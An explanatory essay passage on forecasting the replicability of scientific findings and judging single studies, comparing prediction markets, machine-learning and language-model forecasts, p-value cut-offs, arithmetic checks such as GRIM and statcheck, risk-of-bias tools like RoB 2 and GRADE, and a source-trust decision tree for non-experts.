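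More recent prediction markets have also been somewhat informative. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between prices and outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. Traders again overestimated the success rate, expecting 70 per cent of the replications to succeed when 57 per cent did.

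A funder could use such a market to decide what to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, researchers traded on 41 experiments, knowing that the organisers would repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two others chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

### Statistical models and models that read the text

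In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained a random forest on 131 findings that other researchers had already retested. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random selection of the data and features. The inputs included sample size, effect size, p-value, citations and paper length. A single tree might split the findings by whether the sample is above a certain size, then by whether the finding is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions are harder to detect with the same number of people, and the model rated them as less likely to replicate.

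The researchers repeatedly trained the model on four-fifths of the findings and tested it on the rest. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, whereas always forecasting failure would have been right 57 per cent of the time. It correctly identified 80 per cent of the failures but only 56 per cent of the successes. The researchers then registered forecasts for Camerer's 21 experiments before the results were available, and 71 per cent were right, compared with 86 per cent for the markets, a difference of three findings.

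Altmejd and colleagues point out that no forecaster could be right every time. If every finding were true and each replication had 90 per cent power, even the best possible forecaster would wrongly predict the result of about one replication in ten.

In 2020, Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi used the text of papers to predict whether their findings would replicate. They converted each paper's words into numbers that reflect how other scientific papers use those words, then trained a classifier on papers with known replication results. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* reports 68 per cent accuracy for deep-learning methods that use only the article. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi later trained a model on 388 replicated studies and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers.

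Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the later model's training data, which can inflate its measured accuracy if the test included copies of papers it had trained on. They also found that its predictions followed language style, which doesn't affect whether a finding is true. A model that relies on style may fail in a field with a different writing style, or once authors learn to imitate the style it associates with success.

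### Forecasts made before the outcomes were public

The largest test of human and machine forecasts is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It included the 164 papers that Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate. Mody and colleagues (2026) report forecasts for 3,000 papers in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, but had only 37 high-powered replications to check them against. Prediction markets classified 73 per cent correctly and discussion groups 68 per cent.

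Three machine systems did much worse. One used markets in which computer programs traded, and the others analysed features of the papers and their arguments. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems learned to imitate human experts' forecasts modestly but failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. Andrew Tyner told The New York Times (2026) that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive", but that they might have some value.

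Language models are hard to test on older replications because the results are on the internet and probably in the models' training data. Hiding a paper's title does not help much if the model recognises the experiment. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models answer as if they were participants in 14 studies with known replication outcomes, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model scored 77 per cent on F1, which combines the share of predicted replications that were real with the share of real replications that the model predicted. Nine of the 14 findings had replicated, so predicting that every finding would replicate would have scored 78 per cent.

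Collecting forecasts before the outcomes are public avoids the problem. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, did this in a contest for automated forecasts. According to its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received the text of each claim, with its p-value and effect size where available, and could use any automated method, including language models. The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25.

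In the first round, none of the ten teams beat 0.25 on 132 claims. The organisers then released those outcomes as training data, and in the second round all 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. Claims with forecasts in the top fifth replicated 78 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the bottom fifth. In the third round, the claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, and only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25 on the 41 claims with results. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams' forecasts may have been too high because findings had replicated more often in the earlier rounds. These comparisons use each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they somewhat overstate how well the teams did.

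### Whether anything clearly beats the p-value

The share of findings that a judge classifies correctly depends on how many of them replicated. A fairer way to compare studies is to measure how often the judge gives a higher score to a finding that replicated than to one that did not, because guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on any set of findings.

| Judge | Findings | Classified correctly | Pairs ranked correctly |
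|---|---|---|---|
| p-value of 0.005 or less | 103 | 72% | 72% |
| Markets, four projects | 103 | 73% | 83% |
| Random forest, held-back findings | 131 | 70% | 77% |
| Random forest, registered forecasts | 21 | 71% | 73% |
| SCORE markets | 37 | 73% | 76% |
| SCORE discussion groups | 37 | 68% | 76% |
| Contest, first round (median) | 132 | 51% | 53% |
| Contest, second round (median) | 130 | 63% | 66% |

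On the same 103 findings, the markets were right 75 times and the p-value rule 74 times, but the markets ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly and the rule only 72. The 83 per cent is calculated from the rank correlation of 0.57 between prices and outcomes that Gordon and colleagues report. The markets did better on pairs because prices can take many values, whereas the rule gives the same forecast to all findings on the same side of 0.005. If prices were reduced to a yes or no, divided at 0.50, they would rank only about 73 per cent of pairs correctly. Exact p-values might also rank more pairs correctly than a single cut-off does. The random forest ranked 77 per cent of pairs correctly, but on a different set of findings, which may have been easier to forecast.

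The Replication Index post shows that the rule and the markets made nearly the same number of correct forecasts overall, but their results differed by field. In social psychology, where a third of findings replicated, the rule correctly forecast 44 of 54 outcomes and the markets 41. In the other fields, the rule correctly forecast 30 of 49 and the markets 34, while forecasting success every time would have been correct for 32.

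A second direct comparison used Marcoci's 29 claims about COVID-19. The organisers of a market on those claims set the starting prices from the original p-values. The starting prices were right about 22 claims and the final prices about 20, so several rounds of trading by people who could read the papers did not improve on the p-values, though a difference of two claims could easily be chance.

There is also evidence that cues other than the p-value help. Altmejd and colleagues found that their random forest was less accurate when they gave it only the original effect size and p-value. However, a forest trained on about 100 cases may overfit, which a fixed rule cannot do. Market prices also helped to predict the outcomes of the 103 findings after allowing for the p-value rule, so researchers know something that the p-value does not show.

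Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a fixed p-value rule with the best machine forecasts on findings whose outcomes were not yet public. The contest's organisers could have made this comparison, but they seem to have reported only how entries compared with constant and random guesses. A preprint on the first two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, adds that the best second-round models matched or beat earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. On Gordon's 103 findings, forecasting a 71 per cent chance of replication when p is 0.005 or less and 28 per cent otherwise gives a Brier score of 0.20, the level the organisers wanted machine forecasts to beat consistently. The rule might do worse on the contest's claims, because the two percentages come from the same findings used to score it. The strongest language models of late 2026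 may already do better than the rule, but there seems to be no published test of them on outcomes that were not yet public.

A small advantage would be hard to detect. Suppose a complex model is right five percentage points more often than the rule, and the two disagree on a fifth of the findings. Researchers would have to try to replicate about 625 findings to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, more than twice the 274 claims that SCORE tried to replicate.

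A funder can apply the p-value rule to the published findings that a proposal builds on, but not to the proposed study's own result. About 28 per cent of the findings with p-values above 0.005 replicated, so rejecting every project that relies on one would lose some good projects. The funder could instead pay to replicate the finding before funding the rest of the project. Researchers can game the rule by trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.005, and the rule also depends on the reported p-value being correct.

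## Rules and checklists for judging a single study

Anyone with a calculator can check some of the numbers in a paper, but checking how the researchers ran the study takes more knowledge. People without that knowledge can still check who is making the claim and whether other experts agree.

### Checks that need only arithmetic

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) describes a check on averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If 28 people answer a question, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 28. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so a paper that reports this mean contains a mistake somewhere.

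The test works best on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values between consecutive whole numbers are possible, so a wrong mean picked at random has a 72 per cent chance of failing. If each person's score is the average of three questions, 84 values are possible and the chance falls to 16 per cent. With 100 or more answers, every value is possible, so the test cannot detect a wrong mean.

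Brown and Heathers examined 260 articles in leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine had at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. Nine cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 28 per cent. The articles whose data were not sent may contain more errors than the nine, since Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found in 2011 that papers had more reporting errors when their authors would not share data.

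Most impossible means probably have innocent causes. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, a total of 140 from 27 answers gives a mean of 5.19. Authors also mistype numbers, round them wrongly or forget to mention that a score averages several questions. A single failure is therefore a reason to ask for the data, but many failures are more worrying. In 2017 Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Brown used GRIM and similar checks on four papers about diners at a pizza buffet, all from one laboratory at Cornell University. They reported about 150 inconsistencies, and Cornell later found that the head of the laboratory had committed academic misconduct.

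Readers can check p-values with a free program called statcheck. It searches a paper for results in psychology's standard format, which gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value. It then recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers. Suppose a paper reports t = 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.034. The usual two-tailed p-value is 0.068, which is not significant. The authors may have made a mistake or run a one-tailed test, for which 0.034 is correct, without saying so. Dougherty and Horne used statcheck for their counts of errors in psychology and neuroscience articles.

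In 2017, Michèle Nuijten, one of statcheck's developers, and her colleagues compared its results with a check by hand. Depending on how they treated unclear cases, the program caught 85 to 100 per cent of inconsistent p-values and passed 96 to 100 per cent of consistent ones. If we take the lowest figures and suppose that 100 of 1,000 p-values are inconsistent, the program would flag 85 of these and 36 of the other 900, so about 30 per cent of its flags would be false alarms. Some of these would be p-values that researchers had adjusted because they ran several tests, which is good practice.

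Statcheck cannot read most tables or papers in other formats, but it is fast enough for journals to run on every submission. Nuijten and Wicherts later reported that errors fell more steeply in two psychology journals that did this than in two similar journals that did not. Neither check can detect a bad experiment or a whole set of invented answers that was analysed correctly.

### Counting tests against hypotheses

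Authors can also print correct numbers but mislead readers about how they found them. On a fishing expedition, researchers search their data for anything significant and then write as if they had predicted it. Gigerenzer and Marewski (2014), in *Surrogate Science*, proposed a rule of thumb for spotting this, which they called the f-index:

f = number of statistical tests reported / number of hypotheses stated.

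They treat an f above 1 as a sign of fishing and an f of 1 as no sign of it. They did not validate the rule, and nobody else seems to have. A researcher could validate it by calculating f for papers whose findings others have tried to replicate, or by comparing papers with their preregistered plans.

There are two reasons to expect the rule to do badly. First, a cut-off of 1 would flag most papers. *Publication Bias* (2021), a study of experiments from a software engineering conference, found an average of 7.95 tests for 2.41 hypotheses, which gives an f of 3.3. Second, some of the additional tests may be good practice, such as checking that a result survives a different method of analysis.

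The other reason is that f is lowest when authors hide their fishing well. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes, none with a real effect, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result. If the paper reports only that result, with a hypothesis written to match, f is 1. Researchers can also fish by collecting data until the result is significant, and the paper may still report only one test. Gigerenzer and Marewski cite a calculation that someone who starts with ten observations in each of two groups, and tests after each new one, can get a false positive 22 per cent of the time.

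Gigerenzer and Marewski acknowledge part of this problem when they call f a conservative estimate, since authors may leave out non-significant results. But authors who openly report all their exploratory tests will look worse than authors who hide them. The same article criticises "surrogate science", the attempt to infer the quality of research from a single number, and applying the cut-off of 1 mechanically would be an example. A high f is more useful as a reason to look for a registered plan.

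### Why adding up points failed

Reviewers of medical trials have often used checklists to judge the methods. By the 1990s they could choose among many scales that awarded points for good practice and added them up. In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues applied 25 of these scales to the same 17 trials, which compared a newer form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, with the standard one. For each scale, they divided the trials into high and low quality and compared the results.

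| Number of scales | Trials the scale rated high | Trials the scale rated low |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No significant advantage for the newer drug | Significant advantage |
| 7 | Significant advantage | No significant advantage |
| 12 | Similar to the low-rated trials | Similar to the high-rated trials |

A doctor who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on the scale. Chance may explain some of the conflict, because each group contained only a few trials. Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, also objected that Jüni's team had tested an outdated 1991 version of their checklist.

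Adding up cues with equal weights worked well in Dawes's studies of prediction, where people had chosen cues that were all related to the outcome. Many quality scales, however, included items unrelated to bias. Harri Hemilä's web page *Quality of studies included* gives two examples. A calculation of statistical power concerns a trial's precision, and a clear description of who could take part concerns the people its results apply to. Suppose that ten items are uncorrelated with one another, and that one has a correlation of 0.30 with bias while the other nine have none. The total of all ten has a correlation with bias of only 0.30/√10, or about 0.09.

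A total score also lets good practice in one area offset a serious flaw in another. A trial loses a few points if the people measuring the outcome knew who had received which drug, but it can regain them with a thorough description of the patients.

Jüni's team found that single items could be more informative. When the people assessing the outcome knew which treatment each patient had received, trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by an average of 35 per cent. But the confidence interval ran from 1 to 57 per cent, and borderline results like this one (p = 0.046) often fail to replicate. Two other items, concealing the next patient's allocation and handling withdrawals properly, had no significant association with the results.

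Larger studies have produced conflicting results about blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who receives which treatment. According to Hemilä, *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) found no association between double blinding and treatment effects in 276 trials. In 2012 Jelena Savović and colleagues combined data from nearly 2,000 trials and found that those without double blinding exaggerated benefits by about 13 per cent on average, mainly when the outcome was a matter of judgement. In 2020 Helene Moustgaard and colleagues found no average difference in 1,153 trials. Blinding is still worth checking, especially for outcomes such as pain, but its cue validity is uncertain.

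### Risk-of-bias tools and how far their users agree

Cochrane, a non-profit network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has mostly abandoned scales. In 2008 Lundh and Gøtzsche found that 41 of its 50 review groups on treatments recommended judging components separately, and nine recommended a scale. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2. Reviewers use it to judge one result from a trial in five domains:

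1. how the researchers assigned people to groups
2. departures from the planned treatment
3. missing data
4. how the researchers measured the outcome
5. whether they chose which result to report after seeing the data

In each domain, reviewers answer questions such as whether the people assessing the outcome knew who received which treatment. An algorithm turns the answers into a suggested rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is the worst of the five domain ratings, and reviewers can override any rating if they give a reason. As in a fast-and-frugal tree, one serious flaw can determine the overall rating, whatever the trial did well.

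Taking the worst rating also magnifies disagreements. Suppose two reviewers each rate a domain as low risk 80 per cent of the time and differ on 10 per cent of domains. If the domains are independent, they will disagree about whether the overall risk is low in about 18 per cent of trials.

Real reviewers have agreed much less than that. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014) compared ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with Cochrane's earlier tool. Cochrane's authors rated 66 trials as high risk, but outside reviewers called 45 of those "unclear". For the current tool, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four people rate a random sample of trials. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials*, then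 tested whether detailed written instructions would help. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Tool | Trials | Agreement on the overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Cochrane tool | 108 physical therapy trials | 0.02 |
| RoB 2 | Random sample | 0.16 |
| RoB 2 with written instructions | First five | 0.11 |
| RoB 2 with written instructions | Next 11 | 0.42 |

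The instructions also seem to have saved time, since the average fell from 168.5 to 41 minutes per trial, though practice may explain part of this. Writing the instructions and practising with them took about 40 hours, which the time saved would make up for after about 19 trials, more than the 16 in the table. Another review team needed almost six hours of staff time per study. If each of a funder's 200 applications relied on one earlier trial, rating all the trials would take about 137 hours at 41 minutes each and nearly 1,200 hours at the other team's speed.

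Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, attribute the low agreement to RoB 2's complexity and offer a simpler tool with six core items. For each item, reviewers first judge what happened in the trial, such as whether participants knew their treatment, and then how much bias it could have caused. The panel that designed the tool preferred items that non-experts could judge easily. Four of the first five inexperienced reviewers made mistakes on an item about analysing people in the groups they were assigned to, so the panel dropped it and changed another item to cover part of the same problem. After that, inexperienced reviewers consistently gave the right answers on the core items.

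In these tests, an answer counted as correct if it matched the one that two of the tool's designers had agreed on, and each reviewer assessed only one trial. The tests show that people can follow the instructions, but not how often two independent review teams would agree or whether the trials that pass have more accurate results.

GRADE, another widely used system, is for judging all the studies on a question together. As *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome that matters to patients. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Reviewers then lower it to "moderate", "low" or "very low" if they find problems of five kinds:

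- risk of bias
- results that conflict between studies
- studies of different people or treatments from those in question
- too little data
- signs that some studies were never published

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) reported favourably on agreement between raters in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023), which summarised several such studies, reported agreement ranging from fair to substantial, depending partly on the raters' experience. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* (2026) compared earlier reviews and rated all the evidence again because the original reviewers might have differed in strictness.

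GRADE can still help a reader who has only one study. A well-run trial with 60 patients has a low risk of bias, but the evidence may be only moderately certain because there is so little of it.

### Rules for readers who cannot judge the method

Someone who does not know what allocation concealment is cannot use RoB 2. In *Science* in 2022, the science education researchers Jonathan Osborne and Daniel Pimentel proposed a fast-and-frugal tree for such readers. They argued that no school course can teach people enough science to evaluate the evidence on most questions, so schools should teach them how to decide whom to trust. The tree has three main questions:

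1. Is the source credible? A conflict of interest, such as a financial stake in the claim, counts against it.
2. Does the source have expertise in this subject?
3. Do the relevant experts agree?

A reader who answers no to question 1 or 2 should look for a better source. If the experts agree, the reader accepts their view; otherwise, the reader finds out what they disagree about.

There is good evidence that conflicts of interest are a useful cue. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27 per cent more often than others. Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual risk-of-bias items, so checking who funded a study can reveal something that checking its methods misses. But manufacturers pay for many trials of new drugs, so a reader who rejected every sponsored trial would have little evidence left. A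 conflict of interest is a better reason to look for independent confirmation than to reject a study.

Question 2 protects readers from experts who speak outside their subject. More than 31,000 people with science degrees signed the Oregon Petition, which denied that greenhouse gases would seriously disrupt the climate, but hardly any of them were climate scientists.

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they judge independently. If 25 experts are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but only 60 per cent of the time if 24 of them repeat what the other one thinks. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the same point in 2001, when he discussed how a novice can choose between rival experts.

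There seems to be no published study of whether people who use the tree reach more accurate conclusions, but researchers have studied the habit of checking sources. In 2019 Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew reported that professional fact-checkers soon left an unfamiliar website to look for information about it elsewhere, while historians and students tended to stay on the page and were often misled. In a later study of 499 high-school students, Wineburg and colleagues taught some of them this habit in six lessons, and those students improved more than the rest.

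Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned unreliable sites. Readers who use the tree can be misled in the same way if they answer its questions from unreliable sources.

### Whether such rules defer too much to authority

Critics can object that the tree teaches people to obey authority, even though science advances because people question it. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Two little-known Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that bacteria caused most ulcers, and won a Nobel prize for this work in 2005. A reader who used the tree in 1984 would have rejected their claim.

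Defenders of the tree can reply that outsiders who judge for themselves would make many more mistakes. Suppose 100 dissenters challenge an expert consensus and five of them are right. A reader who always sides with the consensus is wrong five times. A second reader studies the arguments and accepts 60 per cent of the correct dissenters and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones. This reader misses two correct dissenters and believes 19 mistaken ones, which is 21 errors. The second reader may still do better if missing a correct dissenter is much worse than believing a mistaken one.

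A harder objection is that outsiders need some knowledge to recognise the relevant experts. Homeopaths know more about homeopathy than anyone else, and they agree that it works. Goldman answered that novices can sometimes check an expert's record. Someone who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens when astronomers said it would. This works less well in fields where predictions take decades to check or are too vague to be proved wrong.

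The tree also gives little help with a new study, because other experts have usually not had time to reach a view on it. A funder could use the tree to check the established claims behind a proposal, but a funder that also required experts to agree with the new idea would have turned down Marshall and Warren.
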